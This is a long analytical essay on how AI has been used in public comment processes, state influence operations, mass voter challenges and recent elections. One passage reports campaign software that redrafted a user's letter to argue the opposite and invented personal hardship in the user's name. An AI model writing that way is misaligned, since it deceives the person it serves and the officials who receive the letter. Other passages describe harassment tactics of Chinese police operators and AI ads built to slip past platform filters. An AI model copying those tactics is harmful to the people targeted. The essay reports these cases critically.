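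In spring 2026, the regulators' staff recommended delaying the rules by a year. Green reports that the regulators had taken note of local opposition, but this doesn't prove that the letters caused the recommendation. If they did, fewer than 100 letters affected millions of homes. An agency that seldom hears from the public is easy to target, because a group can dominate the comments without sending many.

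Open Road Renewables wanted to build a 94-megawatt solar farm in Morrow County, Ohio. It reviewed the public comments opposing the project and found at least 34 from people who had apparently given false names or falsely claimed to live in the county, according to WYSU (2026). The Ohio Power Siting Board still denied the permit. It found that the project met the other legal requirements but failed to serve the public interest, as Kowalski reported in *Ohio blocks big solar farm, despite apparently fake public comments*.

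The board described local opposition as strong and united. But when the developer removed duplicate, anonymous and unverifiable comments, nearly half of those from nearby towns supported the project, according to Canary Media. The developer had an obvious interest in that result. Inventing 34 residents doesn't require AI, and the fake comments may not have decided the case. The board also relied on a reversal by its own staff, and some critics say one town council member's vote essentially derailed the project.

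The campaign for Paramount's takeover of Warner Bros. Discovery used real people rather than invented ones. In August 2026, a group called Neighbors for Strong Communities texted Californians that Paramount might leave the state unless Attorney General Rob Bonta settled a lawsuit against the merger. Its website offered to help them write to him. In *I Typed ‘Block the Merger.’ AI Revised it to ‘Drop Your Opposition.’* (2026), Antell, a documentary researcher, describes typing a message that thanked Bonta for trying to block the deal. The site's software drafted an email in Antell's name that asked Bonta to drop his opposition and described a painful search for work, which Antell had never mentioned.

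The group's co-founder, Tanner Kelly, also founded Influent, the company behind the software. Kelly called the letters "AI-assisted" and said the campaign is independent of Paramount, but would not say who pays for it. Users could review a draft before sending it, and Antell didn't send this one. It's not known how many people sent letters that misrepresented their views, or whether the letters affected Bonta. More than 5,600 opponents of the merger signed a letter of their own.

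Bots have also interfered in a consultation on vaping policy. The researchers who found them called it the first documented large-scale case in a formal public health consultation (Sarwar, 2026, *AI bots are now trying to sabotage public health policies*). The problem therefore isn't limited to fights over energy and business, but detecting bots doesn't show that they changed the policy.

Sometimes the number of comments is in doubt. The White House's budget office proposed new rules for federal research grants, which critics said would put political influence ahead of scientists' judgment. The official website appeared to show an enormous response, but analysts told *Science* it was unlikely that 500,000 people had commented. Marcum and Paine (2026), in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, note that until recently people could raise the site's comment count to any number they liked, so someone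 could have made the response look enormous without writing any comments. An inflated count can hurt the people who did write, because it gives officials an excuse to dismiss them.

Fake comments were a problem long before ChatGPT. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by the broadband industry produced about 8.5 million in favor of repeal, and a 19-year-old student, working without a language model, submitted over 7.7 million against it. The commission went ahead with the repeal.

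AI removes one clue that investigators used to rely on, repeated text, because a language model can word every letter differently. Older campaigns often submitted the same few paragraphs thousands of times, so an agency could group the copies and count them as one argument.

### Can officials recognize letters written by AI?

In the best-known experiment on this question, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 35,000 emails on six issues to roughly 7,200 US state legislators in 2020. People wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3 wrote the rest. On three issues, legislators answered both kinds at statistically indistinguishable rates. On the other three, they answered the AI's emails less often, but only by about 2 percentage points on average.

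Many offices answer almost everyone with a standard letter, so a reply doesn't show that a legislator took the email as evidence of public opinion. The experiment does show that emails from a model much weaker than today's could get past the staff who read legislators' mail. Staff may be more suspicious now, but that doesn't help them tell a forged letter from one that a real constituent wrote with a chatbot.

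### Checking who sent a comment

California responded with SB 1159, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 30, 2026. Under the law, AI systems don't count as people for the purposes of the state's laws on public meetings, rulemaking and public records. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), it also bans knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person has contacted a government agency. People may still use AI to write their own comments, as long as they don't send far more than an ordinary person would.

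The new ban on AI impersonation might not have applied to the case that inspired it. If CiviClick didn't use AI in Southern California, the ban wouldn't cover its emails, even if every sender denied writing them. It's also unclear whether the ban would cover the merger letters, since a real person has to press send.

The law will also be difficult to enforce. It lets agencies use detection tools that AI developers must provide, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159 (Cabaldon)* (2026) describes those tools as identifying audio, images and video, so they would be little help with an emailed letter. The same analysis notes that no agency treated AI systems as people before the law existed, so its practical effect is unclear.

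Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed the bill. They pointed out that officials might have to question people about their identity to find out who wrote a comment. California lets people speak at local public meetings under an alias, which can protect a tenant who criticizes a landlord or an employee who criticizes a large local employer. An agency could also mistake a real person for a bot and ignore the comment.

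An agency can catch some forgeries without detecting AI. When two county commissioners in North Carolina replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline, the supposed senders didn't know what the commissioners were talking about. An agency could automate this check by sending each commenter a confirmation link, although a forger who controlled the email address could click on it.

Identity checks don't have to be perfect to make comments useful again. In the earlier example, suppose they stop nine out of ten fake floods, so that one gets through 5 percent of the time instead of half. A flood would then raise the regulator's belief to 89 percent, close to the original 94.

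Checks on commenters have to be easy enough that real people still comment. The Southern California district is considering human verification for all submissions. Kelly Hickler, a planner who advises on online meetings, told Planning Magazine that asking for a ZIP code would be less intrusive, but a forger can look one up in seconds. Stronger checks would exclude more forgers and probably more residents, including people who comment online because they care for children or work shifts. Small organized groups could comply more easily, since a trade association can have an employee fill in the forms.

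### Asking a random sample

Officials could check a random sample of comments to estimate how many are genuine. If staff had chosen the 172 people in Southern California at random and all of them had answered, the district could have estimated the share of unauthorized emails to within about 7 percentage points. Staff would have needed to telephone people or write to them more than once to get enough replies, but that would still have been much less work than checking 20,000 emails.

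Even a perfect audit wouldn't reveal what the other 17 million residents thought. The district could have found out by surveying a random sample of the whole region. With 1,000 replies, it could have estimated support for the rules to within about 3 percentage points, apart from any bias in who answered. A group can't flood such a survey, because the pollster chooses whom to ask.

A survey would probably help scattered majorities more than any other remedy, since people wouldn't have to organize to be heard. But it would count a passing opinion as much as the opinion of someone who can't afford a new heater, and much of what officials learn from comments is how strongly people feel. Respondents would also need to know what the rules would do, and their answers would depend on whether the question mentioned only the price of a heat pump or only the lives saved. Lobbyists would therefore have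 a reason to fight over the wording, and they are much better placed to do so than the public.

### Weighing arguments instead of counting comments

The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs US federal rulemaking, doesn't require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. Marcum and Paine, who both handled public comments in government, write that few comments in the largest proceedings contain information that would help improve a rule. If 20,000 letters make the same point about costs, an agency can answer that point once, whether or not the letters are real.

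Agencies still have to find the useful comments. Federal rulemakings drew an average of about 279,000 published comments a year from 2008 to 2015, and 1.52 million a year from 2016 to 2025. Most of the later period came before ChatGPT, so AI didn't start the growth. In October 2026, a federal advisory body asked for views on how agencies should process comments. Software can group similar letters and pick out new arguments, but a language model can produce thousands of arguments that look new and aren't worth answering.

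Counting comments is harder to give up when a decision is partly political, such as how much households should pay for cleaner air. Southern California's air board includes elected officials, who have good reason to care whether a rule is popular. If the board considered only expert arguments, it could overlook what most residents wanted.

Relying on arguments also favors whoever can produce the best ones, which has usually been industry groups, because they can hire economists and engineers to criticize an agency's estimates. AI may help volunteers more than industry groups, since volunteers have no experts of their own. A tenants' group that used a language model to find an error in an agency's cost estimate would need to submit only one comment.

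## Who gains from automated intelligence work?

Most intelligence work, from profiling opponents to monitoring critics, requires access to source material. A language model can do much of the reading and sorting for a few dollars, but only with material its user can get. A tenants' group, for example, needs a copy of an agency's cost estimate before it can find an error in it.

| Task | Material needed | Who usually has it |
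|---|---|---|
| Reading a bill or budget | The text | Anyone, once officials publish it |
| Profiling a politician | Votes, speeches, social media posts | Anyone |
| Finding ineligible voters | Voter rolls, death and address records | Partly public, but governments have the best records |
| Identifying a protester | Camera footage, ID photos, phone data | Police and phone companies |
| Learning an opponent's plans | Internal documents | The opponent, unless someone leaks them |

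Suppose it costs $1,000 to analyze a set of records by hand. A ministry that owns the records pays only that, while a watchdog group also pays $4,000 in fees and legal costs to get them. If AI cuts the cost of analysis by 90 percent, the ministry's total falls from $1,000 to $100 and the watchdog's from $5,000 to $4,100. The watchdog's total rises from five times the ministry's to 41 times. If the records were free online, both would pay $100 with AI.

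### China's "cyber special operations"

One of the most detailed accounts of police using AI against critics comes from a ChatGPT user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement and banned. The user mostly asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on "cyber special operations", covert campaigns against critics of the Chinese Communist Party at home and abroad.

One report claimed that 300 operators were doing this work in the user's province, and others mentioned similar teams elsewhere. OpenAI concluded that the whole effort involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. The operators used AI to monitor and profile people, translate, and write posts. They relied mainly on models that ran on their own computers, including the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, so no AI company could see how they used them.

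The user's reports described more than 100 tactics. Operators said they had posted abusive replies to the dissident Hui Bo to provoke him into arguing, then filed thousands of reports with X claiming that his answers broke its rules. They also made dozens of accounts that looked like his. OpenAI found that X had restricted Hui's account and that a search for his name brought up the imitations, though it could not confirm that the false reports had caused the restriction. Other operators spread a fake obituary and gravestone photos for Jie Lijian, a dissident who was alive.

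Some of the tactics were offline. The user described officers interrogating a young woman in China whom they suspected of posting a pro-Taiwan tweet and putting up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives. In the United States, operators allegedly posed as immigration officials to warn a dissident that their public statements had broken the law.

### The campaign against Sanae Takaichi

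In mid-October 2025, the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who had criticized human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia and would soon become prime minister. The plan included negative comments, complaints to Japanese politicians from email accounts posing as foreign residents, accusations that she leaned far right, and posts stirring up anger over the cost of living and American tariffs.

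ChatGPT refused to help with a campaign. About two weeks later, the user asked it to edit a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. An AI company's refusal evidently does little to stop a police force that has its own models.

The campaign had almost no visible effect. OpenAI found the campaign's hashtag, which means "right-wing symbiont", on X, YouTube, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv. None of the videos it found on one YouTube channel had more than four views. Most of the tweets got no engagement, and the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108 views. The operators later switched to a more natural Japanese version of the hashtag, which suggests that their models or translators had made a mistake. According to the user, platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days, so OpenAI probably missed some of the activity.

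Results elsewhere were only slightly better. In one update, the user counted over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of the posts, or less than 0.3 percent, got over 300 shares or comments.

### Why the police can gain without an audience

According to the user's reports, some dissidents had lost followers, become less active or given up. OpenAI couldn't verify most of this, and officers who write status reports have a reason to exaggerate. Three of the accounts the operators attacked, including Hui's, were still active in late November 2025. But the claims are more believable than similar claims about Japanese public opinion would be, because it is easier to frighten one person than to persuade millions.

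This case supports the view that established institutions gain, because the police can act on what they learn. Five activists could run the same open models and write equally unpleasant posts about a police chief, but they couldn't look up who owned an anonymous account, arrest that person or visit their employer.

The police still use 300 operators in one province, which is evidence that AI has not replaced people, since a force that could automate the whole job wouldn't need them. However, OpenAI gives no staffing figures from before the police had these models, so AI may have allowed the same number of people to do far more. A government can also afford to keep staff whom a small group would have to do without.

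### What GoLaxy offered and what it did

GoLaxy, a Beijing company that grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, sells software for monitoring and influencing public opinion. In 2025, Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University obtained 399 pages of what appeared to be its internal documents. According to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*, the files describe collecting millions of data points from social media, building psychological profiles, and using AI to create personas suited to individual targets.

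The company had profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American political figures and thought leaders. Its material on Taiwan was more detailed. In an essay in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), the Vanderbilt researchers described charts that gave the GPS location of government institutions, along with their political leanings and their stance on China. GoLaxy had also profiled more than 5,000 Taiwanese accounts.

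A profile doesn't prove that anyone used it. According to the essay, GoLaxy's active operations appeared confined to the Indo-Pacific, and the company was only positioning itself to expand into the United States. GoLaxy denied providing technical support for activities in Hong Kong and Taiwan. When Axios published *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), the documents were not yet public and Axios couldn't verify them. Vanderbilt has since released them.

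Ohlberg (2026), in *Outsourcing Influence*, compared GoLaxy's ambitions with its practice. The fake accounts researchers found in the files were at an early stage and did not seem to be running sophisticated campaigns. The company had trouble creating Facebook personas and was short of money. To avoid detection, each persona had to post from one device with a stable internet address and keep to one time zone, which made running many personas expensive. Ohlberg found that most systems across the industry still depended on human operators and that fully autonomous ones were largely in testing.

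GoLaxy's customers may gain more from monitoring than from personas. A 2016 directive made Chinese government units at every level responsible for responding quickly to public criticism. Courts, hospitals, universities and tax bureaus now routinely pay companies to warn them when complaints start to spread. Many vendors compete for this business, so even a small city can buy the service. A hospital may therefore identify residents who are angry about it before they find each other online.

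AI saves these institutions less on Chinese-language comments, because the Communist Youth League alone organizes 20 million part-time volunteers to post them. They have far fewer skilled staff who can write in foreign languages, and Ohlberg expects generative AI to help most with this shortage.

Much of GoLaxy's American material could have come from public posts and records. A trade association or a volunteer group could use the same methods to profile the dozen council members deciding on a housing development. Neither would need a leak or a government contract, so this kind of profiling gives institutions less of an advantage than surveillance does.

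### Surveillance and protest before generative AI

The evidence about facial recognition, an older kind of AI, is stronger. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Beraja, Kao, Yang and colleagues compared Chinese government purchases of the technology with records of local unrest. Local governments bought more of it after unrest, and these purchases reduced later unrest.

The study is better evidence of a political effect than a count of fake accounts because it measured protests rather than online activity. Only the state had large amounts of public camera footage and photographs of citizens to match it with, so protesters could not have gained equally by buying the same software.

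Facial recognition identifies people, but language models could extend surveillance to what they write, including private messages, complaints and meeting notes that police previously had too few staff to read. The study can't show how much difference that would make.

### Six people and 89,000 voter challenges

The best-documented attempt by a small group to use automated searches against a much larger one took place in the United States. Most states let private citizens challenge other people's eligibility to vote. In 2021, Georgia explicitly allowed anyone to file unlimited challenges against voters in their own county.

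ProPublica obtained records from 30 of the state's 159 counties and found about 100,000 challenges since the change. Six right-wing activists filed about 89,000 of them, an average of nearly 15,000 each. One of the six, Frank Schneider, started with 13 challenges in March 2022 and filed almost 15,800 that October.

Software makes it easier to work at this scale. EagleAI, which the Georgia doctor Rick Richards developed, compares voter rolls with other databases and lists people who may have died or moved. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that opposes mass challenges, describes this as "simple list matching", so EagleAI is not evidence about generative AI, despite its name. It does show what can happen when searching takes little effort and the law lets one person act on thousands of results.

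The group behind a voter challenge can also stay hidden. David Sumrall, the head of the Republican Party in Bibb County, Georgia, challenged nearly 800 voters with an EagleAI spreadsheet that someone had sent him. He told a reporter that it came from "very smart people" but wouldn't name them (Blankenship, 2024, *A data tool being used to challenge voter registrations*). The list included 159 students who shared a university's address. The county board rejected all the challenges.

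### How many challenges succeeded

Three later counts cover 2024. The Brennan Center requested records from officials in nine states, according to Colorado Newsline's *Brennan Center report predicts mass voter challenges likely in midterm elections* (2026). The Associated Press surveyed 45 Georgia counties for *Republicans challenge more than 63,000 voters in Georgia, but few removed* (2024), and The Atlanta Journal-Constitution collected data from four large counties around Atlanta. The Georgia figures for 2024 overlap.

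| Source | Area and period | Challenges | Voters removed, or challenges otherwise upheld | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProPublica | 30 Georgia counties, 2021–2023 | About 100,000 | About 11,100 | 11% |
| Colorado Newsline | Parts of nine states, 2024 | At least 185,232 | At least 5,477 | 3% |
| Associated Press | 45 Georgia counties, from July 2024 | Over 63,000 | Fewer than 800 | About 1% |
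| The Atlanta Journal-Constitution | Four metro Atlanta counties, from July 2024 | Over 45,000 | Fewer than 50 | About 0.1% |

Most of the successes in the first row left voters registered but in a "challenged" or similar status, which can require them to prove their eligibility before their votes count. At least 8,700 voters were put in such a status, and at least 2,350 lost their registrations.

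Protect Democracy's *Analyzing mass voter challenges in 2024* found a higher removal rate in a separate set of about 35,000 challenges from six states. Officials had removed about 15 percent of the challenged voters, mostly in Florida, but it was unclear whether they did so because of the challenges. More than half of the challenged voters were already on officials' lists of people who might have moved.

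These numbers are small relative to the effort, and many of the removed voters had probably moved away. For comparison, Joe Biden won Georgia by about 11,800 votes in 2020. But challenges can hurt eligible voters even when few succeed. Joseph Riggs, who was living in a tent in Forsyth County, had registered at a P.O. box. After one of Schneider's first 13 challenges, the county removed Riggs from the rolls, and he did not vote in 2022. To attend a hearing on a workday, he would have had to lose wages and take a long ride.

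Rejected challenges also take up officials' time. In Gwinnett County, a group called VoterGA filed 37,000 challenges in 2022. Between five and ten experienced staff worked on them all day, six days a week, and removed no ineligible voters as a result, according to Ms. Magazine's *A Jim Crow-Era Voter Suppression Tool Is Back* (2026). At five minutes each, 37,000 challenges would take about 3,100 hours, or a year and a half of full-time work for one person. If the challengers wanted to keep election offices busy or make the rolls look unreliable, they could succeed without winning any challenges.

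In some places the final count comes later. An Iowa county received 921 challenges in August 2026, and staff contacted every challenged voter. After a hearing, 894 cases remained open, according to the Johnson County Auditor's Office (2026). Officials planned to remove those voters if they showed no qualifying activity in the November election. The office doesn't mention what software, if any, the challengers used.

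### Better data or better arguments

EagleAI's main weakness was its data. Georgia's election officials could check Social Security death records through ERIC, a consortium of states, while EagleAI searched online obituaries. Richards said in a recorded call that he wanted the data ERIC got automatically, and that it would make his product much more effective. A more capable model wouldn't have solved this problem, because an obituary doesn't show which of two people with the same name has died.

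Generative AI might also help challengers tailor mass challenges to individual voters. Federal law bars systematic removals of voters from the rolls within 90 days of a federal election, and the Justice Department said in 2024 that this covered challenges compiled with programs like EagleAI. Barbara Luth, who chaired the Forsyth County board, wanted "more individualized evidence", according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. An AI agent could search for each voter separately and write 10,000 different case files. The files might be no more accurate than a spreadsheet, but officials would take longer to reject them.

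Activists have also been trying to get their tools into government. Campaign Legal Center's *ELLY and Psephos* (2026) describes how EagleAI became two products with new names, which its developer markets to election officials. Groves's *Georgia election board promotes new voter-roll tool ahead of midterms* (2026) reports that an investigator for Georgia's State Election Board sent lists of voters to one county's registrars in June 2026. Testing found that ELLY had wrongly flagged one voter as dead and another as voting twice.

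After the November midterms, a Republican member of Forsyth County's election board challenged dozens of ballots using a tool built by a member of the Election Integrity Network, an activist organization. The tool listed four of the voters as dead. Clark, Blau and Harris (2026), in *A Tool Built by Election Deniers Said These Voters Were Dead*, found that all four were alive, including a 24-year-old.

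Meanwhile, the federal government has been seeking the records that activists lacked. The Justice Department sued more than two dozen states for their voter lists, according to OPB's *As DOJ prepares to share state voter data with DHS* (2026), and planned to run them through a Homeland Security database to look for noncitizens and dead people. By July, 16 states had handed over their data, though courts had blocked many of the requests. In 2025, a member of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, signed a data agreement with a group that wanted to match Social Security records with voter files. It is unclear whether the group received any records. If activists got such records, their searches would be more accurate, but their influence would depend on allies in government.

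### Reading what institutions publish

Citizens can use the same tools on the government. In Kenya, chatbots helped people understand a long, technical finance bill. In Brazil, volunteers began building a program called Rosie in 2016 to flag suspicious expense claims by members of Congress. CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom in California, uses AI to search legislative hearings, votes and donations for possible stories. These projects rely on documents that officials already publish, so software saves their users most of the labor.

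The GoLaxy leak shows how much time a language model can save. The files Goldstein received were in Mandarin and at first looked like spam. Goldstein pasted sections into a model and learned by the next morning that they described a system for influencing public opinion. Benson, who speaks Mandarin and has lived in Taiwan, was skeptical at first, then studied the files more closely. The model helped Goldstein decide that the files deserved an expert's attention, which is often the hardest step for a small newsroom or volunteer group that has a thousand pages and doesn't know what is in them.

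But Goldstein had the files only because they had leaked. When The New York Times asked GoLaxy for comment, the company began deleting pages from its website, including a section on its government relationships. Ohlberg could study what ordinary Chinese agencies bought because they publish procurement records, but military and intelligence units typically don't disclose the details of their purchases.

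Access is a problem in democracies too. To count voter challenges, the Brennan Center asked 42 state and local government bodies for records, and some refused or sent incomplete ones. American Oversight's *Watchdog Sues DOJ for Records* (2026) announced a lawsuit less than a week before the midterms to find out how the federal government was using ELLY. If the group wins, a language model could read the records in minutes, but the election is already over.

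Governments could help outsiders most by promptly publishing budgets, contracts and procurement records in formats that software can read. Personal data needs more care. Journalists can use public voter rolls to check whether officials have removed eligible people, but six activists also used them to file 89,000 challenges to voters' eligibility.

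## What happened in elections where AI was used heavily?

Election results are an unusually clear measure of political success because officials count the votes and publish the totals. But they don't show what would have happened without AI, and the four contests below also differed in their candidates, issues and voting rules.

| Election | Most visible uses of AI | Money and members | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
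| New York mayor, November 2025 | Mamdani's chatbots for organizing volunteers, Cuomo's attack ad | Cuomo had richer backers, Mamdani had more volunteers | Mamdani won |
| Japan, July 2025 and February 2026 | Team Mirai's tools for collecting views on policy | Larger parties had far more of both | Team Mirai won 1 seat, then 11 |
| Hungary, April 2026 | The governing party's attacks on the opposition party Tisza | The governing party spent far more on ads, Tisza had over 2,500 local groups | Tisza won 141 of 199 seats |
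| Armenia, June 2026 | Attacks on the prime minister, many from Russian networks | Unclear who spent more, but the governing party had the advantages of office | The governing party won 64 of 105 seats |

### How campaigns used AI in 2024

Before the 2024 elections in Taiwan and India, many fact-checkers and journalists expected a flood of realistic fake videos. For *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) interviewed 72 people there to find out what happened instead. In Taiwan they interviewed people who work against manipulation, such as fact-checkers and officials. In India they also interviewed influencers, consultants and advertisers who made the content.

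They sorted AI portrayals of politicians by whether the use of AI was obvious and whether the portrayal was flattering:

| | Obvious AI | Hidden AI |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering | "Soft fakes", such as India's prime minister as a dancing rapper | "Auth fakes", such as a speech dubbed into another language with the candidate's approval |
| Hostile | "Deep roasts", such as opposition leaders' faces in a Bollywood scene about failure | "Deepfakes", such as a speech altered to include a controversial statement |

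Deepfakes in this narrow sense were comparatively rare. Indian creators often made it obvious that their images were AI-generated, because a cartoonish image could deliver the same message with less risk of a defamation case. The consultant Ritwick Shrivastav said that people who understood the message "do not care whether the image is real".

Creators also had reputations to protect. One, who ran a popular Instagram page and had founded a marketing firm, said he would lose future work if people in his small industry caught him doing something shady. Indian fact-checkers saw fewer cloned voices made with ElevenLabs' software after the company started charging users about a dollar a month. The fee was trivial, but paying it linked them to an identifiable account.

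A fake also had to seem plausible to people who knew the situation well. The head of the Taiwan FactCheck Center doubted a video of an American politician endorsing a Taiwanese party because a real endorsement would have made headlines worldwide. Creators mostly saved deepfakes for short periods of confusion, such as border clashes or the media blackout before a vote.

Anonymous and foreign operators have less to fear from courts or lost clients. AI mainly helped them work in more languages and formats and avoid detection. Some Indian operators still paid people to post, because labor was cheap, but used ChatGPT to vary the captions so that the posts looked less coordinated.

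Small teams working openly also benefited. Shrivastav, who is from northern India, could work anywhere in the country because his local staff used ChatGPT to translate for him. The interviews cover how and why people used AI, but not whether it won anyone votes.

### Hungary

Hungary's governing party, Fidesz, was much less cautious than the Indian creators and published realistic fakes under its own name. One AI-generated video showed a young girl waiting for her father to return from war, and then his capture and execution. It got 714,000 views on one of the party's Facebook pages and 842,000 on another. Fidesz was trying to convince voters that a Tisza government would drag Hungary into the war in Ukraine.

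Other AI videos showed Tisza's leader, Péter Magyar, as a puppet of Ukraine's president. Krekó, Demény and colleagues report in *Hungary's 2026 Election* that pro-government media also circulated an AI-written "Tisza program" that included a tax on pets. A newspaper about these invented promises went to every household despite a court ruling.

Demény, Krekó and colleagues (2026) found in *Synthetic Influence* that Fidesz and its allies used AI videos the most. The only significant opposition user they found was the Democratic Coalition, which won no seats. Tisza used little AI content, according to *Breaking the Spell* (2026), a review of its campaign and first 100 days in power.

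Covert Russian networks also attacked Tisza. Meta found that Doppelganger began targeting Hungary in March with claims that Tisza would make shady deals with Brussels. Operators of a separate Russian network had created some Facebook pages months earlier and posted real news on them to look authentic, then renamed the pages all at once just before starting their campaign. Meta removed both efforts before the election. But experts cited by the Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory traced at least 90 percent of the election's disinformation to domestic sources.

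Fidesz also had much more money for advertising. According to Political Capital, a Hungarian think tank, the party and its allies spent €9.2 million on political ads on Google and Meta in the first nine months of 2025, 87 percent of the national total. International observers reported in ODIHR's *Hungary's parliamentary elections* (2026) that the party's advantages blurred the line between party and state.

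Tisza won anyway, with 55.8 percent of the domestic party-list vote to 36.3 percent for Fidesz. This ended 16 years of government under Prime Minister Viktor Orbán.

In a telephone survey of 1,000 adults a few weeks before the vote, 73 percent of social media users said they had seen manipulative AI content. Of those who had seen it, 37 percent said they had at some point believed a fake was real. But 90 percent of respondents considered such videos completely unacceptable in politics.

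The party's message about the war did not spread far beyond its own voters. The share of Hungarians who saw an immediate threat of war fell from 46 percent in 2025 to 29 percent in 2026. While 78 percent of government supporters believed that Ukraine and Western actors were trying to draw Hungary into the war, 62 percent of the wider public rejected that claim. This is some evidence that the videos had limited effect, but fear might have fallen even further without them, and people can disapprove of a technique that still influences them.

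A change in advertising rules provides better evidence about reach. Google and Meta stopped accepting political ads in the European Union in the autumn of 2025. Fidesz's allies got around the ban by running AI videos with fictional scenes and no recognizable politicians, which the platforms' filters often missed. When a platform removed an ad, the allies sometimes relaunched it almost immediately. Political Capital concluded that these tricks didn't make up for the advertising Fidesz had lost.

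As in the takedown reports, the side that posted more did not get more engagement. On some platforms, Fidesz published two to three times as much as Tisza. In the last week of the campaign, Orbán posted 81 times on Facebook and Magyar 61 times, but Magyar's posts got about 50 percent more interactions in total, or about twice as many per post.

Tisza relied heavily on local organizing. Its 2,500 semi-independent groups, called Tisza Islands, campaigned in cities and villages, and Magyar visited more than 700 towns and villages. Turnout reached 79 percent. This supports the view that a mass movement can beat a rich institution, but it is weak evidence about AI's effects unless the local groups were using AI out of public view.

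Fidesz had many other problems. Voters were unhappy about living standards, corruption and public services. Leaked conversations between Hungarian and Russian officials undermined the party's claim to defend national sovereignty. Magyar, a former Fidesz supporter with inside information, often warned the public about smears before they appeared. Ten months before the election, 53 percent of Hungarians already considered him competent to be prime minister, compared with 44 percent for Orbán.

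Fidesz lost despite using AI, but it isn't clear that the party would have done better without it. Fact-checkers writing in Tech Policy Press warned against judging how well disinformation works by who wins an election. If Fidesz had won, many people would have credited its videos on equally weak evidence.

### Armenia

In Armenia, the most conspicuous AI content attacked the governing party. Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan wanted closer ties with the European Union, and Russia-linked networks targeted him online for months. *Armenian election campaign features rampant Russian disinformation* reports that the networks' false claims about Armenia got 45 million views between April and November 2025, citing figures from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. Armenia has only 2.5 million registered voters, but the claims circulated in eight languages, so many of the viewers were probably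 abroad.

For *Noise Without Effect*, Marinier and Châtelet (2026) searched TikTok for Pashinyan's name in the weeks before Armenia's vote. Most of the videos they found were hostile to him, and most of the top accounts used AI. One video showed him and the presidents of Turkey and Azerbaijan eating Armenia. The AI videos did not necessarily get more views than the others. The searches simulated users in Paris, so voters in Armenia may have seen something different.

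Some of the content came from people with no known connection to Russia. One prominent account belonged to a clip maker in Azerbaijan who also sold AI videos for special occasions. GlobalHye, an Armenian diaspora group in the United States, used AI content and urged people to vote Pashinyan out. It also reposted a false video, apparently from a Russian operation, that accused him of selling Armenian television to a Turkish company. The repost brought the operation's video to GlobalHye's own audience.

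In Armenia's parliamentary elections, Pashinyan's party, Civil Contract, won 49.8 percent of the vote but fell short of the 70 seats it wanted for a constitutional majority. Strong Armenia, the party of the Russian-Armenian billionaire Samvel Karapetyan, came second with 23.2 percent and 29 seats (Wojtasiewicz 2026, *Pashinyan's party wins parliamentary elections*). A Russian network had promoted Strong Armenia with AI-generated personas who also appeared in videos.

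International observers found that fake accounts had spread false content, but that this content did not feature prominently in the campaign debate. Their report, ODIHR's *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2026), also described some candidates' AI-generated attacks on their opponents.

The observers' account suggests several stronger influences on the result. Public television favored the governing party, and some public employees faced pressure to attend its events. The authorities were prosecuting several opposition figures, and Karapetyan had been under house arrest since December. Russia restricted Armenian exports and threatened harsher measures, which might have frightened some voters into supporting the opposition and angered others into supporting the government.

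It is also hard to say which side had more money. Before the official campaign, parties spent substantial sums they did not have to report, and no rules covered spending by outside groups. Companies sponsored expensive events that promoted the government's policies, while a billionaire led the main opposition party.

In both Hungary and Armenia, the most conspicuous AI content supported the losing side, which was the government in Hungary and the opposition in Armenia. Both losing sides also wanted friendlier relations with Russia, so voters may have been rejecting that message rather than the way campaigns delivered it.

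A small effect could still have kept a minor party out of parliament. Prosperous Armenia, a businessman's party, won 3.9893 percent of the vote and missed the 4 percent threshold for entering parliament, according to JAMnews' *Final election results in Armenia* (2026). Fewer than 300 more votes would have been enough, even if every registered voter had taken part. Nobody has shown that AI caused the shortfall.

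### Fakes in the last days of a campaign

Confusion is easiest to exploit just before a vote, when there is little time for a correction. Three days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a deepfake video appeared to show the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing. Demény and colleagues note that her support was 44 percent in a poll before the video spread and 40 percent in one published the day before the election. A difference that small could easily be due to chance, and Connolly won with 63 percent of first-preference votes.

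In Slovakia's 2023 election, a fake voice recording spread two days before the vote, during a legal ban on campaigning. Two polls that week had put the party Smer ahead of its rival Progressive Slovakia, by 1.5 and 0.5 points. Smer won by about five points. The recording could have contributed, but Smer was already leading, and polls are often wrong by a few points.

### New York and Japan

Zohran Mamdani's campaign for mayor of New York is a better example of using AI to organize people. It used chatbots for this and said it had more than 100,000 volunteers. His opponent Andrew Cuomo, a former governor, had the support of outside groups that spent tens of millions of dollars. Cuomo's campaign posted an AI-generated ad that showed criminals supporting Mamdani, then deleted it. Meta found that the Israeli network with 248,000 Instagram followers had also targeted the race with a small cluster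 of bots, but did not report which candidate the bots supported.

Mamdani won with just over 50 percent of the vote to about 41 percent for Cuomo. The chatbots may have saved organizers time, but Mamdani also had a popular message about the cost of living, and Cuomo had resigned as governor after sexual harassment allegations. New York also matches small donations eight to one with public money, which helps candidates who lack rich supporters. Mamdani's win shows that volunteers can beat concentrated money, but these other factors make it unclear how much AI contributed to the volunteers' success.

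Japan's Team Mirai resembles a small organized group. It had far less money and fewer members than the country's established parties. The AI engineer Takahiro Anno founded it in May 2025, and supporters could use a chatbot to suggest changes to its policy platform. The party won one seat in the upper house that July and 11 of the 465 seats in the lower house in February 2026.

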